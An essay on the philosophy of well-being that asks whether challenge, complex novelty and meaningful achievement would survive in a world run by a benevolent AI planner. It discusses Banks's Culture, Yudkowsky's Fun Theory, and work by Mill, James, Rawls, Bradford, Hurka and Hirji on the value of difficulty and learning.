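# Challenge and novelty as human goods, and whether they can survive in a world run by AI

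## The claim, and the fictional society that prompted it

Some philosophers and writers about the future hold that people need more from life than comfort, safety and pleasure. They think a good life also contains high challenge, which means tasks that take effort and skill and that the person can fail. It contains complex novelty, or new experience that teaches the person something, rather than mere variety. And at least some of what the person does has consequence, in that a lasting result that matters beyond the activity depends on it. Artificial intelligence makes this a practical worry because people's lives might be run by an AI planner, an AI system (or group of them) able and willing to arrange their lives better than they could themselves. Such a planner might give everyone whatever they asked for and so leave them nothing hard, new or important to do.

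The usual example is the Culture, a civilisation that the novelist Iain M. Banks invented for a series of science-fiction books. The New Atlantis' *The Ambiguous Utopia of Iain M. Banks* describes the Culture's Minds as artificial intelligences of almost infinite power, which govern the worlds where the citizens live. In *A Few Notes on the Culture*, Banks (1994) wrote that machines do the manufacturing and that whatever work people do is "indistinguishable from play, or a hobby". People live for about 350 to 400 years, can switch off pain, and have glands that release mood-altering drugs on command. Nothing is compulsory. The starships run themselves, and Banks described the status of the humans aboard as "somewhere between passengers, pets and parasites".

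Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI and its risks, took up the Culture in Fun Theory, his essays of 2008 and 2009 on what would make a technologically perfected future worth living in. His charge, in *Amputation of Destiny*, is that life there is neither especially challenging nor especially novel. The Culture has incredibly complicated games, but their results do not endure or become part of the story of a player's life. A citizen's future is "not an unpredictable thing about which to be curious". Anyone who wants something asks a Mind how to get it, and the Mind helpfully provides it and never tells the person to work it out alone. So people have little use for becoming stronger or cleverer, and Yudkowsky suspects a link between that and their habit of choosing to die after four hundred years or so. (He objects as well to people having to live beside far superior minds at all.)

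Banks anticipated part of this problem. He wrote that people hate to feel exploited but also hate to feel useless, and that the Culture's humans would find a life of mere enjoyment "slightly empty". He offered two remedies. Factories can use more or less human supervision, depending on how much of it people want to do. And Contact, the branch that deals with other civilisations, does good works that let everyone else feel useful vicariously. Contact is small, so nearly everyone is in this second group, and the average citizen rarely meets one of its ships. Banks also acknowledged that new technology no longer changes daily life much in the Culture. Families hand down aircraft through several generations, and a visitor from our world might find the general stability either very peaceful or rather disappointing, depending on temperament.

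Yudkowsky rejects good works as a justification for the citizens' lives. He argues that their lives either are good enough to justify themselves or need to change, and that rescuers eventually run out of people to help anyway. That choice seems too strict, because a life can be good on the whole and still lack something that useful work would add, which is roughly what "slightly empty" means. His stronger point is that the Minds could do the good works faster and better themselves, so people who are given the work just to feel needed are not actually needed.

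None of this is evidence about real people. Yudkowsky wrote *31 Laws of Fun*, his summary of the series, for would-be authors as well as futurists, and novelists need to give their characters trouble that real people in the same situation might not need.

### Mill's question and James's holiday

Real people had this worry long before Banks. The English philosopher John Stuart Mill had wanted since 1821 to reform the world, and he thought his happiness was safe because it depended on a distant goal that he could always get closer to but never fully reach. In his *Autobiography*, Mill recalled asking himself in the autumn of 1826, when he was twenty, whether he would feel great joy if every change he hoped for in institutions and opinions could happen "at this very instant". The answer was "No!", and he felt that he had nothing left to live for.

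Mill's question fits an AI planner closely, since under one all the reforms arrive at once and the reformer has no work left. Mill also asked more generally whether, if the reformers succeeded and everyone were free and comfortable, the pleasures of life, "no longer kept up by struggle and privation", would cease to be pleasures. He worried about novelty in music too. The octave has only five tones and two semitones, he reasoned, so composers can combine them in a limited number of ways, few of them beautiful, and there might be no room for a long succession of Mozarts.

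Mill's "No!" is weak evidence that success would be empty. He was already in what he called a dull state of nerves, and for months afterwards hardly anything else pleased him, even music. He blamed an education that had trained him to analyse but done little for his feelings, and he blamed having won some distinction too young. The fear lifted when he read Wordsworth in 1828 and found in the poems a joy that had "no connexion with struggle" and that every improvement in people's condition would make richer. He therefore came to reject the idea that pleasure depends on struggle. But he still held that most people are happy only when they have their minds fixed on something other than their own happiness, such as an art or the improvement of mankind. This helps the defenders of challenge, because people would need aims of that kind even in a world without hardship.

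William James, the American psychologist and philosopher, had a milder version of the experience at Chautauqua, an assembly for lectures and wholesome entertainment beside a lake in upstate New York. In *Talks to Teachers on Psychology* (1899) he described a town with a college, a chorus of seven hundred voices and every sort of athletic exercise, and without poverty, drunkenness, crime or police. He went for a day out of curiosity and stayed a week, spellbound. When he left, he was astonished to feel relief and caught himself saying, "This order is too tame." He decided that the place lacked "precipitousness", by which he meant strength, intensity and danger, because its ideal had already been achieved and nobody there was fighting for anything.

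James was judging as a visitor. He wrote of what excites "the looker-on at life", but what makes a life worth watching need not make it good to live. He also revised his first reaction. From the train he saw a workman high up on an iron construction near Buffalo, and realized that railway bridges, freight trains and mines demand courage every day. He had missed it because he knew heroism only from romances. By the end of the lecture he had concluded that a life is significant when it combines courage and endurance with an ideal, which must have some novelty for the person who holds it. He thought people would always have chances to combine them. But the workers who first reassured him were doing jobs that somebody had to do, and in the Culture machines would do them.

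### Good in itself, or good for something

Mill and James both felt that something was missing, and explaining what it was requires distinguishing final value from instrumental value. A thing has final value if it is good for its own sake, and instrumental value if it is good as a means to something else. Money has only instrumental value, while hard training might have both.

The distinction matters because a planner can replace one means with another. If difficulty is good only because overcoming it feels good, people lose nothing when a planner produces the same feeling another way. But if difficulty is good for its own sake, or is part of something that is, a planner can't provide that good without the difficulty.

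Philosophers use "well-being" to mean whatever is good for a person for its own sake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* uses the standard division into hedonist, desire and objective-list theories. Supporters of these theories disagree a good deal about the value of challenge.

Hedonists hold that well-being consists in the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. On this view, challenge and novelty count only when people enjoy them, and a citizen who feels just as good without them is just as well off. The best-known objection is Robert Nozick's experience machine, which would give its user a lifetime of convincing experiences, such as writing a great novel. Nozick thought plugging in would be a big mistake, because people want to do certain things, not just to have the experience of doing them.

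Hedonists reply that people who aim at pleasure tend to miss it, while people who lose themselves in a book or a game get it. The belief that such activities, including challenging ones, are worthwhile in themselves may therefore be useful even if it is false. According to *Wrongness, Welfarism and Evolution* (2007), a review of Roger Crisp's work, Crisp, a contemporary hedonist, argues that the evolution of values gives reason to doubt whether accomplishment has any value beyond enjoyment. But natural selection presumably explains why people prize pleasure as well, so hedonists have to explain why the same doubt doesn't apply to pleasure.

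Desire theorists hold that a person's life goes well to the extent that they get what they want, so it matters a great deal exactly what they want. An AI that proves a theorem satisfies someone who wanted it proved, but not someone who wanted to find the proof herself. A planner can satisfy her only by withholding the proof. A person who wants no challenge loses nothing when there is none.

That last result seems less convincing if the person has never known anything else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an orphan monk whose life has been so sheltered that he has no conception of being a cook or a gardener, and who therefore chooses to stay a monk. A citizen who grew up in the Culture might likewise have no conception of struggle. Cases like this lead some desire theorists to ask what people would want if they knew all the facts. This amendment gives the defender of challenge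 only limited help, because the theory still counts only desires that people actually have. A hard task that the citizen would have wanted, had she known better, does her no good while she does not want it. Full information also might not lead her to want challenge. John Rawls imagined a brilliant Harvard mathematician who knows all her options and wants above all to count the blades of grass on the university's lawns. Some philosophers accept that this would be the best life for her.

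Objective-list theorists hold that certain things are good for people apart from any pleasure they bring or desire they satisfy. *The Elements of Well-Being* gives as examples knowledge of important matters, friendship, significant achievement, autonomy and pleasure. It doesn't list challenge or novelty by name. But achievement involves challenge, if an achievement is a result that someone brings about competently through a difficult process, and knowledge involves complex novelty, since a person who meets nothing new learns nothing. In *The Value of Achievements*, Bradford (2012) appeals to the exercise of the will to explain why difficulty should add value.

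The common complaint about such lists is that they are elitist, because they imply that contented people are missing something they neither enjoy nor want. Hybrid theorists respond by counting achievement as good for a person only if that person enjoys or wants it. On this view, a planner that replaces achievement with an equal amount of pleasure still does harm, but only to people who would have cared about achieving.

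### How strong a claim?

Defenders of challenge and novelty make different claims, and a single writer can shift between them. In *31 Laws of Fun*, Yudkowsky warns that people without enough novelty get bored, which is a claim about what causes a feeling. He also states flatly that people should make their own destinies, a claim about what is good that does not depend on whether anyone gets bored.

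The most modest version of the claim is that challenge and novelty cause happiness. A hedonist can accept this, and psychologists can test it. But it gives a planner little reason to preserve challenge and novelty, since the planner might find another cause of the same happiness or alter people so that they no longer get bored.

In a stronger version of the claim, challenge and novelty are among the things that are good in themselves. Losing them would be bad even for someone who never noticed, but health, safety and long life are also goods and may outweigh the loss.

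The strongest version of the claim is that no life is good without challenge and novelty, however healthy, loving and pleasant it is. This is hard to believe, because it implies that a happy small child who dies young did not have a good life, and that a life of the tranquil contemplation Mill learned from Wordsworth is not good either. Most of the serious dispute is over the weaker claim that challenge and novelty are two of several things that are good for their own sake.

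Bradford (2016), in *Achievement, wellbeing, and value*, points out that people can sacrifice well-being for an achievement. If the sacrifice is worthwhile, achievement may have value apart from any benefit to the achiever, as an intrinsic good or as something that gives a life meaning. So someone could be a hedonist about well-being and still think the world would be worse without achievement.

### The argument in steps

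Put as an argument, the case against a world run by AI goes like this:

1. High challenge, complex novelty and consequence have final value in a human life.
2. People can have these goods only if human effort makes a difference.
3. An AI planner removes that difference, because it can do better whatever a person attempts.
4. So an AI planner removes these goods.

The conclusion follows if "makes a difference" means the same thing throughout, but it may not. A citizen who practises the violin for ten years doesn't change the world's supply of good music, but she does learn to play. If the difference has to be one to the world, the second premise is true of consequence by definition but doubtful for challenge and novelty. A sonata is no easier to play because a Mind could play it better, and a proof of Pythagoras's theorem is new to each student who finds it. If a difference to the person's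 own skill and knowledge is enough, the second premise becomes plausible for challenge and novelty, but the third then looks false, because the planner's ability to play doesn't give the violinist that skill. The argument is therefore strongest for consequence.

Hedonists reject the first premise, and desire theorists accept it only for people who want challenge and novelty.

Defenders of play reject the second premise. They can cite the philosopher Bernard Suits, who defined a game as a voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles. Banks partly agrees with them, since his citizens work as a hobby. But he also gave them Contact, so he evidently did not think play was enough.

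Yudkowsky rejects the third premise. He objects to the Minds' presence as well as their meddling, but he thinks a powerful AI need not be like a Mind. It could probably be neither sentient nor meddlesome, so people's efforts would still have a point. The world might run on stable rules that are the same for everyone, and people would plan their own futures within them. Such an AI would need a lot of restraint, because he argues in *31 Laws of Fun* that just offering a way around a challenge makes the challenge feel less real, even to someone who diligently refuses to take it.

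Some people, not only hedonists, would gladly be rid of the struggle. A person can accept all three premises, agree that the planner would take away real goods, and still want the planner because they think ending disease and poverty matters more than keeping those goods. To answer them, a critic must show either that the loss is larger than it looks or that no life is good without challenge and novelty.

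## What makes difficulty valuable

The first premise of that argument is that high challenge is good for its own sake, and the moods of Mill and James are not much evidence for it. Yudkowsky argues for it in *High Challenge*, a Fun Theory essay of December 2008. He begins with a familiar prophecy, in which machines do all the work, engineering included, and people sit back and own the capital. Won't they get bored? No, the prophet answers, because they can play computer games, far better ones than ours. But a computer game contains tasks that take effort. So people will also have programs that take over whenever they get stuck or lose interest. Now one programmer is making the game harder while another makes it easier, and it would be simpler to write an easy game in the first place. Players want gold and experience points, after all, and an easier game hands out more gold per hour. By the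 end of this reasoning the game is a screen that displays "YOU WIN" forever. (Perhaps, Yudkowsky adds, someone will build a robot to stare at it.)

The reasoning goes wrong by assuming that people play only for the gold. Someone who did would be better off with the screen, and hardly anyone wants the screen. But it doesn't follow that difficulty is good in itself. A hedonist can say that people play because they enjoy it, that the enjoyment needs some resistance, and that a designer should include exactly as much difficulty as produces the most enjoyment. This view doesn't lead to the screen either, so the story is a good answer to people who value only the prize, but not to the hedonist, who is the more serious opponent.

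Yudkowsky distinguishes goals that people finish from activities worth continuing. Many goals can't give purpose to a very long life, because a person who reaches them has nothing left to do. In his terms, a valuation over "3D states" depends only on what the world is like at one moment, such as whether it contains cancer. A valuation over "4D states" depends on the whole stretch of time, including how things came about. He thinks that in the long run people need goals that are "good to pursue and not just good to satisfy".

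A snapshot includes people's brains, and so their memories of a climb, but it doesn't show whether the climb happened. Suppose two people with identical brains are standing on a summit. One of them climbed it, and a machine put the other there a minute ago with memories of climbing. A snapshot would be the same for both, so anyone who thinks the climber has something the other person lacks values the history itself, not just the memories of it.

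Sometimes, though, the result matters far more than the work of reaching it. Yudkowsky imagines someone who has spent twenty years working on a cure for cancer, learning new skills and making friends and allies. An alien superintelligence then offers her the finished cure for thirty dollars. She should take it, he says, because the suffering of even one patient outweighs any fun she might have in solving the problem. This limits the claim a good deal, since nobody should leave a disease uncured for the sake of the researchers. In his view the researcher still loses something, but far too little to count against the cure. The case is also extreme. Most of what people do is more important than game gold and less important than curing cancer, and he gives no rule for things in between, such as a theorem or a good dinner.

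He uses a race to explain what a challenge needs. The other runners must be real, and the runner must have a real chance of losing. Physical determinism doesn't remove that chance, but an outside intelligence that has chosen the winner does. The runner must rely on her own skill and willpower rather than press a button marked "Win". She must also be conscious and experience the race. An unconscious process that simulated it trillions of times a second would be no substitute. A planner that secretly arranged for everyone to win now and then would take away the real chance of losing, even if nobody ever noticed.

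The condition about effort should require only that the result come about through the person's own abilities, wherever she got them. Yudkowsky remarks that nobody designs their own leg muscles, so a runner uses strength that isn't hers, and that a race between robot cars would be a purer contest between the designers. But the designers didn't design their own brains either, so if only self-made abilities counted, nobody would ever have made a true effort.

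None of this explains why effort should be good. John Rawls seems to offer an explanation in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), which he calls the Aristotelian Principle. Other things being equal, people enjoy using their abilities, and they enjoy it more when the ability is more developed or the use is more complex. Someone who is good at both chess and draughts will tend to prefer chess. Rawls suggested that complex activities are more enjoyable because they offer more variety, novelty and room for ingenuity. He also thought this tendency has a limit, because learning becomes more of a strain as skill increases and eventually isn't worth it.

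The principle describes what people tend to enjoy and want, so it supports only the most modest version of the claim, that challenge causes happiness. Because it describes only a tendency, Rawls's mathematician who prefers counting blades of grass can be an exception without being wrong about her own good. If the principle is true, a planner should expect people to ask for hard things to do.

### Effort, structure or the odds of failing

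Philosophers who think achievement is good whether or not anyone enjoys it have had to define difficulty, and they disagree about how. Their debate is fairly recent. Hasko von Kriegstein (2016) points out in *Review of Gwen Bradford* that when Roderick Chisholm summed up Western thinking about intrinsic value in 1968, his list included pleasure, love, proportion and good intention, but not achievement.

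The book under review, *Achievement* (2015), gives the fullest theory so far. Bradford (2016) summarized it in a guest post on the philosophy blog *Featured Philosop-her*. She argues that the value of achievements can't come only from what they produce, as the value of a cure for cancer might, because Paula Radcliffe's record marathon was a great achievement and crossing a finish line has no value in itself. An achievement must also be difficult. Tying one's shoelaces isn't normally an achievement, but it is for Jim, who has only one arm. A passenger who takes a helicopter to the same summit as a climber has achieved hardly anything. The person also has to know what they are doing, although luck may help, as it did in the development of penicillin. An achievement is therefore a difficult and competent process that ends in a product.

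Bradford defines difficulty as intense effort. People also call tasks difficult because they are complicated or need several skills, but she thinks these features make a task difficult only when they make it take effort. *On Being Difficult* (von Kriegstein, 2019) reports her example of conversation in one's native language, which is complex but not difficult.

Bradford explains why effort is good by appealing to perfectionism, the theory that it is good to exercise the capacities most characteristic of human beings. Perfectionists have always counted reason among these capacities. Bradford adds the will, which people use almost constantly but use most when something is difficult. An achievement exercises the will through effort and reason through competence. According to *Not Always Worth the Effort*, Sukaina Hirji's 2018 critique of Bradford's theory, Bradford also holds that exercising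 both toward a single result is worth more than exercising each to the same degree separately.

Hirji also retells the thought experiment that Bradford uses as evidence. Smith and Jones write equally good novels. Smith has the usual mix of frustrating and productive days. Jones loses his wife, his house and his dog, struggles with his mental health, and finds the writing agonizing. Bradford judges that Jones achieved more, and since the novels are equally good, she attributes the difference to difficulty.

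The philosopher Thomas Hurka looks at the structure of the task instead. In a public lecture, Hurka (2024) counts achievement as an objective good. He had already explained what makes one achievement better than another in his half of *Games and the Good*, by Hurka and Tasioulas, which treats achievement as the practical counterpart of knowledge. When people know something, their minds match the world, and when they achieve something, they have made the world match their minds, in both cases not just by luck. He argues that successes are worth more when some of them are means to others, just as knowing a theory that explains many facts is better than knowing the same number of unconnected facts.

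He illustrates this with a simple count, which he calls artificial. A goal that someone achieves is worth 1 unit, plus 1 more for every other goal they achieved as a means to it. Seven unrelated goals are worth 7 units. If four of the goals are instead means to two others, two for each, and those two are means to the last, the total is 17, because the bottom four are worth 1 each, the middle two 3 each and the top one 7. With another layer of eight goals underneath, the total for all fifteen is 49.

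In Hurka's view, the features that raise the score also make the task difficult. A longer plan has more places where someone can fail at something crucial, and it takes more skill to keep track of. He would give extra value to precise plans and to plans with varied subgoals, because varied subgoals need varied skills. He would also give more value to goals that extend over more time or more people. In the next lecture, Hurka (2024) includes among these a goal for one's life as a whole and the goal of continuing a tradition that others began.

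But if the same seven goals form a chain, each a means to the next, the bare count makes them worth 28 units, more than the branching plan. This has the odd consequence that a person could make almost anything more valuable by inserting extra steps. Hurka's additions help because they would allow the theory to count only subgoals of different types.

Von Kriegstein thinks Bradford has described one kind of difficulty and missed another. In one of his examples, a dying boy asks his father to chop down a tree and make a great bonfire of it, and asks his mother to hit two home runs in her weekend softball game. The father's task takes more effort, but the mother's is still difficult because she will probably fail. Von Kriegstein proposes that this second kind of difficulty is a low probability of success for people in general, not for the person doing the task.

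Here is how four activities come out under the three definitions. (Jascha Heifetz was a famous virtuoso, and Paganini's caprices are very hard pieces for solo violin.)

| Activity | Difficulty as intense effort | Difficulty as complex means and ends | Difficulty as low odds for most people |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Heifetz playing the caprices with ease | Not difficult for him | Difficult | Difficult |
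| Carrying furniture downstairs | Difficult | Barely difficult | Not difficult |
| Talking in one's native language | Not difficult | Arguably difficult | Not difficult |
| Winning a lottery | Not difficult | Not difficult | Difficult |

Von Kriegstein accepts that winning a lottery is difficult but denies that it is an achievement, because nobody does it competently. The last row is therefore less of a problem for his view than it looks.

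### Ease, drudgery, crime and failure

Heifetz is the most troublesome case for Bradford. He plays the caprices flawlessly and without strain, so by her definition he has done nothing difficult, and she accepts that the performance is not an achievement for him. She says it only seems like one because it would be difficult for other talented violinists. Von Kriegstein replies that Heifetz was the one playing, so if it wasn't an achievement for him, it wasn't one at all. He also objects that on her theory his own recreational football is as much of an achievement as Lionel Messi's, as far as difficulty goes, if he tries as hard as Messi does.

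Hirji suggests that a violinist's achievement includes the performance as well as the years of practice. She imagines one who practises for years and then injures his wrist just before the concert. He has the skill, but he seems to have achieved less than if he had played. She thinks the ease of his playing would have been part of the achievement, because it would have shown how far he had developed his ability. She cites Aristotle, who ranked the person who does the right thing gladly above the person who has to force himself. She leaves difficulty out of her definition of an achievement, which is a competent process that ends in a product and tests the limit of one of the person's characteristic capacities, such as the will, reason, creativity or physical ability.

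It is strange to say that something tests a person's limits when he does it with ease, but Hirji presumably means that the caprices take all of the violinist's skill, though not all of his strength, whereas a beginner's tune takes little of either. On that reading, she seems to be right about the virtuoso. But then achievement doesn't always involve high challenge, because someone in no danger of failing isn't facing one. Objective-list theorists who derive the value of challenge from the value of achievement have to settle for the weaker claim that nearly everyone who plays like Heifetz learned to do so by attempting many things they could fail at.

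Von Kriegstein's definition works well for Heifetz and Messi, but less well for cases like a Finn ordering lunch in Finnish, which nearly every adult alive would fail to do. Von Kriegstein presents the proposal as a sketch, and a finished version would probably have to compare people who had a similar chance to learn.

Needless labour is another problem for accounts that tie difficulty to effort. Von Kriegstein borrows the philosopher Doug Portmore's example of doing a set of very simple sums with pencil and paper instead of a calculator. This takes more effort, but it is only more tedious, not more difficult. Bradford can agree, because she counts only effort above a certain intensity. But washing all one's clothes with a basin and washboard is hard work. Bradford accepts that it is an achievement, but says people shouldn't bother because they have more valuable achievements to pursue, such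 as raising a family.

That answer works only for people who are short of time. A citizen of the Culture, with centuries to fill and nothing urgent to do, would have some reason to wash clothes by hand. Bradford might accept this. She points out that people already bake their own bread and brew their own beer when they could easily get better, and she wouldn't be surprised by a revival of old laundry techniques. Still, it seems wrong that effort alone should add so much value to scrubbing shirts.

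Hurka's theory does better with drudgery, because it can assign little value to a plan whose subgoals are all of the same repetitive type. Carrying forty boxes downstairs is worth very little, however exhausting it is. Yudkowsky says futurists should talk about removing "low-quality work" to make room for "high-quality work" but doesn't say how to tell which is which, and Hurka's theory gives a partial answer. The theory handles brute strength less well. In Hurka and Tasioulas, Hurka admits that weightlifters and boxers rely partly on raw power, that his model gives no value to this, and that he doesn't know why people admire it in a boxer but not in a pie-eating contest.

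A burglar who spends a year planning to empty a vault, and succeeds, meets all of these definitions. Some people will say that his skill was good and the theft was bad, and that the bad outweighs the good. That answer is tolerable for a burglary but much harder to accept for a genocide, which can also be difficult to organise. Hurka mentions the problem in a footnote and suggests that anyone troubled by it can claim instead that difficulty adds value only when the aim is good or neutral. Difficulty would then no longer be good wherever it occurs, but this makes no practical difference to the defence of challenge, since people have plenty of innocent aims to choose from.

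Accounts of achievement differ on how much value remains when someone does everything right and fails. In Hurka's model, a person who achieves the six lower goals but misses the top one through bad luck keeps 10 of the 17 units. On Bradford's definition he has no achievement, because there is no product. But he exercised his will as much as if he had succeeded, so most of the value should remain if the will is what matters. Hirji thinks more is lost. In her example, a talented scientist fails to find the cure for a rare disease because a jealous colleague contaminated her samples. However hard she tried, she has not fully realized her ability as a scientist. Yudkowsky demands a true victory, which puts him closer to Hirji and Hurka.

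Hirji has a better case against counting effort, which she adapts from Virginia Woolf. William and Judith are equally gifted siblings in Elizabethan England. William goes to school and then to London, and writes masterpieces. Judith's family fills her days with chores and marries her off against her will. She teaches herself from her brother's books and writes middling sonnets. On Bradford's theory, if Judith had to struggle more than William, her achievement has more essential value than his, and more than it would have had if her life had been easier and her poems much better. Bradford can reply that William's poems are valuable in other ways, and that it was remarkable for Judith to write anything. Hirji grants that Judith's determination was an achievement, but of a different kind, because much of the difficulty lay outside the writing.

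Bradford's distinction between the difficulty of a task and the obstacles around it matters to anyone who wants to improve people's lives without spoiling them. If someone else does the laundry, a good sonnet is still just as hard to write. The distinction also weakens Bradford's own evidence, because Jones's loss of his house and dog wasn't part of writing his novel. Jones may have achieved something by persevering without achieving any more than Smith as a novelist.

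### Is effort just a cost?

A sceptic will think that all these cases begin from a mistake, because effort is a burden. People buy washing machines and hire movers to avoid it. So an activity is worth its result plus the pleasure it gives, minus the trouble it takes. Hirji describes a view close to this, which Bradford calls the Simple Product View, that leaves out pleasure and holds that an achievement is exactly as valuable as its result. The sceptic can also explain why people admire Jones. They admire him because his perseverance shows good character, and because effort is often a sign that someone cares about what they are doing. But a sign of something good need not itself be good, and nobody would wish Jones's troubles on a friend to make the friend's novel a greater achievement.

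Someone who buys a washing machine wants clean clothes, and the purchase shows only that they have better uses for the time. It doesn't show, as the sceptic thinks, that difficulty has no value in itself. Bradford makes the same point about the washboard. Something can be good in itself and still take so much time or effort that people reasonably choose to go without it.

A better test is what people do when they don't need the result. Bradford points to leisure, which people by definition spend on things they do for their own sake. They rest a lot, but many also choose difficult hobbies. A sceptic can answer that the hobbies are fun, but much of the fun is pride in having managed something hard. A carpenter who learned that a helper had secretly been doing the tricky joints would lose some of that pleasure, because it depended on a false belief. This shows that people value doing the thing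 themselves, but not that they are right to, and a hedonist can treat that value as a useful illusion.

Everest is a harder case for the sceptic, who has to regard climbing it as wasted effort when a helicopter would do, unless the climb was more enjoyable than the flight. Some sceptics might say that the climb is the valuable result because it displays courage and tenacity. Bradford replies that this still values difficulty, only under other names. If the sceptic instead says that only pleasure matters, the disagreement is the old one about Nozick's experience machine. Hurka thinks people on the machine lack a real connection to the world, since they believe they are climbing Everest but never achieve any goal. Hedonists think they lack nothing, and neither side has an argument that should persuade the other.

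The sceptic is most convincing when arguing that effort has no value in itself. Heifetz can do something splendid without strain, and the man carrying boxes achieves nothing splendid even if he exhausts himself. A narrower claim can still be defended, that it is good to achieve something demanding through one's own ability, which usually takes effort. This claim supports the premise for most challenges that people would miss, though it gives a planner no reason to make people exert themselves for the sake of it.

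### The appeal to human nature

Bradford argues that demanding activity is good in itself because it exercises capacities characteristic of human beings. Hurka gives a similar account of far-reaching goals, which he thinks exercise rational powers that other animals don't have. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Perfectionism in Moral and Political Philosophy* calls theories of this sort "human nature perfectionism" and notes that their supporters follow Aristotle.

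Yudkowsky agrees about the value but distrusts this kind of answer. He asks why a long life should consist of doing things rather than the passive bliss of a Buddhist heaven. He says he has a mind because natural selection built him to solve problems, but he doesn't think "because it's human nature" justifies anything. He distinguishes human nature, which is what people are, from "humane nature", which is what they, being human, wish they were. His justification is that he doesn't want to become a more passive thing, a "happy blob".

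His distrust seems reasonable. Humans are also unusually good at lying, bearing grudges and organising wars, and nobody concludes that these are good to practise. So perfectionists need some ground for choosing among the characteristic capacities besides the fact that humans have them. Hirji openly aims for a list of capacities that fits people's intuitions about which activities are achievements. But a list accepted because it fits those intuitions can't then be a reason to trust them. It may still help to organise them and to settle a few doubtful cases.

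Yudkowsky's own justification is modest. He has a reason not to become a happy blob because he doesn't wish to be one, and by the same reasoning someone who does wish to be one has a reason to go ahead. He suspects that eternal laziness appeals mainly to people who still have to work, but this is a guess about what people would want if they had it, and he gives only his own preference as evidence.

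A planner could also change the wish to be active, making people who are glad to be passive and would not object afterwards. The justification has some force here, because someone who wants to stay active has a reason to refuse the change, even if she would later be grateful for it. But it doesn't apply to a citizen who grew up in the Culture and never had the wish. To argue that she is missing something, a defender of challenge has to appeal to an objective list of goods and support it with judgements about cases like Heifetz and Everest, because facts about human nature won't prove the claim.

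## What counts as complex novelty, and whether it can run out

People might change their own wishes without a planner doing it for them. Peer, a character in Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City*, lives as software in a simulated world. A program called his exoself edits his mind, giving him a new vocation at random intervals, and each one absorbs him completely while it lasts. He studied the human brain for sixty-seven years and later wrote more than three hundred comic operas. Then he read all the higher mathematics in the library and added several results of his own. After that he took up carving table legs. He has made 162,329 and can imagine nothing more satisfying than reaching 200,000.

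Yudkowsky quotes this passage at the start of *Complex Novelty*, another of the Fun Theory essays, and calls it "utterly horrifying". He doesn't doubt that Peer is happy. His complaint is that the latest leg teaches Peer nothing he hadn't learned from the 162,328 before it, and that a mind which changes so little is "scarcely experiencing time". If Peer can make himself love table legs, he might as well make himself love noughts and crosses. What he lacks is complex novelty, and painting each leg a different colour would give him only variety. (Yudkowsky might carve one leg himself, if it had something non-obvious to teach him.)

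Rawls was much less troubled by a similar life. In his original version of the grass-counting case, a man enjoys nothing except counting blades of grass, and supports himself by solving difficult mathematical problems for a fee. Rawls would first look for another explanation, such as a neurosis that makes the man avoid company. But if counting is all he can enjoy, and nobody can change that, Rawls thinks a life arranged around counting is good for him. This is because Rawls defines a person's good by the plan of life they would rationally choose with full information, and he puts no limit on what that plan may contain.

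Unlike the grass counter, Peer has an exoself that can change him and regularly does. Rawls accepts the counting partly because the man has no better life open to him. If a planner could enable him to enjoy more things, counting grass might no longer be his rational plan, though it is hard to say whether his present tastes or his possible ones should decide. So someone can agree with Rawls about the grass counter without approving of Peer.

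Yudkowsky also treats Peer as a prediction. In his reading, Peer seems to have finished with mathematics, opera and the mystery of consciousness, and to have moved on to table legs because nothing better remained. One commenter on the essay thought instead that the exoself was picking tasks at random and happened to pick an easy one after several hard ones. The passage supports the commenter. So Peer isn't evidence that interesting things run out, though he does show how someone could fail to notice if they had.

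### Learning uses up what there is to learn

Yudkowsky's main example is the Rubik's Cube. Someone who has never seen anything like it can learn a good deal from solving one. She discovers operators, sequences of moves that swap a few pieces and leave the rest alone. She may also discover parity, which explains why no sequence of turns can swap just two pieces. A second scrambled cube may still be hard enough to be fun, but she already has these ideas. A larger cube, or even a four-dimensional one, probably contains less that is new to her than the first did. Yudkowsky learned the ideas from his own first cube, which he worked on on and off for months, even though it couldn't be solved. He later found out from a library book that somebody had taken it apart and put it back together in an impossible position.

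"Learning is fun, but it uses up fun," he writes. An insight is valuable because it makes later problems easier, so the best discoveries also spoil the most future ones. The cube also shows that complex novelty and high challenge don't always occur together. Solving a second cube can take as much patience as solving the first while teaching much less, and a good teacher can explain parity in five minutes to someone who has made no effort.

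It seems to follow that clever people have less fun in total, since they learn faster and use up the supply of novelty sooner. Chimpanzees can spend their lives on tasks that would bore a person. On this reasoning, Yudkowsky jokes, Peer could easily solve his problem by becoming so stupid that carving is difficult again, and so bad at generalising that every table leg surprises him.

As a mind grows, it can gain more interesting problems than it loses. Interesting problems are neither trivial nor impossible for the mind trying to solve them. A chimpanzee can't understand a Rubik's Cube at all, so the cube isn't fun for it. Learning makes some problems too easy, but it also makes some hopeless ones merely very difficult. For example, it is easier to invent group theory after solving the cube. Whether a growing mind gains more than it loses depends on how many problems there are.

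Two comments on *Complex Novelty* challenge its argument from opposite sides. One defends Peer's table-leg carving by imagining a carver with a complete theory of table legs, who has to rethink it when something starts crawling out of the 89,402nd leg. This is a fair point about any long series of observations, because nobody knows in advance which one will be instructive. But it defends carving only as a slow way to learn, and Peer isn't trying to learn anything.

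The other commenter expects people to be able to copy insights directly from one brain to another. Learning slowly would then be a pretence, so an insight would be fun only if it was new to everybody, and there might not be enough such insights for everyone. But for complex novelty, a lesson only has to be new to the person who learns it. Copying would remove the effort of finding something out, and perhaps the point of that effort, but those are losses of challenge and consequence rather than novelty.

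### How many lessons are there?

Yudkowsky roughly compares how many problems a mind can represent with how many of them are interesting. If the mind's size is N, in something like bits, the number of problems it can represent grows like 2^N, because each extra bit doubles the number of possible descriptions. Most of these problems are trivial, hopeless or repeats, so he supposes that the number of interesting ones grows only like N², which he considers a ridiculously low rate. When N is 20, that gives 400 interesting problems out of 1,048,576, or about one in 2,600. When N is 40, it gives 1,600 out of roughly 1.1 trillion.

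Even so, the number of interesting problems at a human scale is enormous. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber (2008), in *Driven by Compression Progress*, estimates that the brain has about 10^10 neurons with 10^4 connections each, or 10^14 in total. If N were 10^14, there would be 10^28 interesting problems, and someone who solved one every second would finish in about 300 billion billion years.

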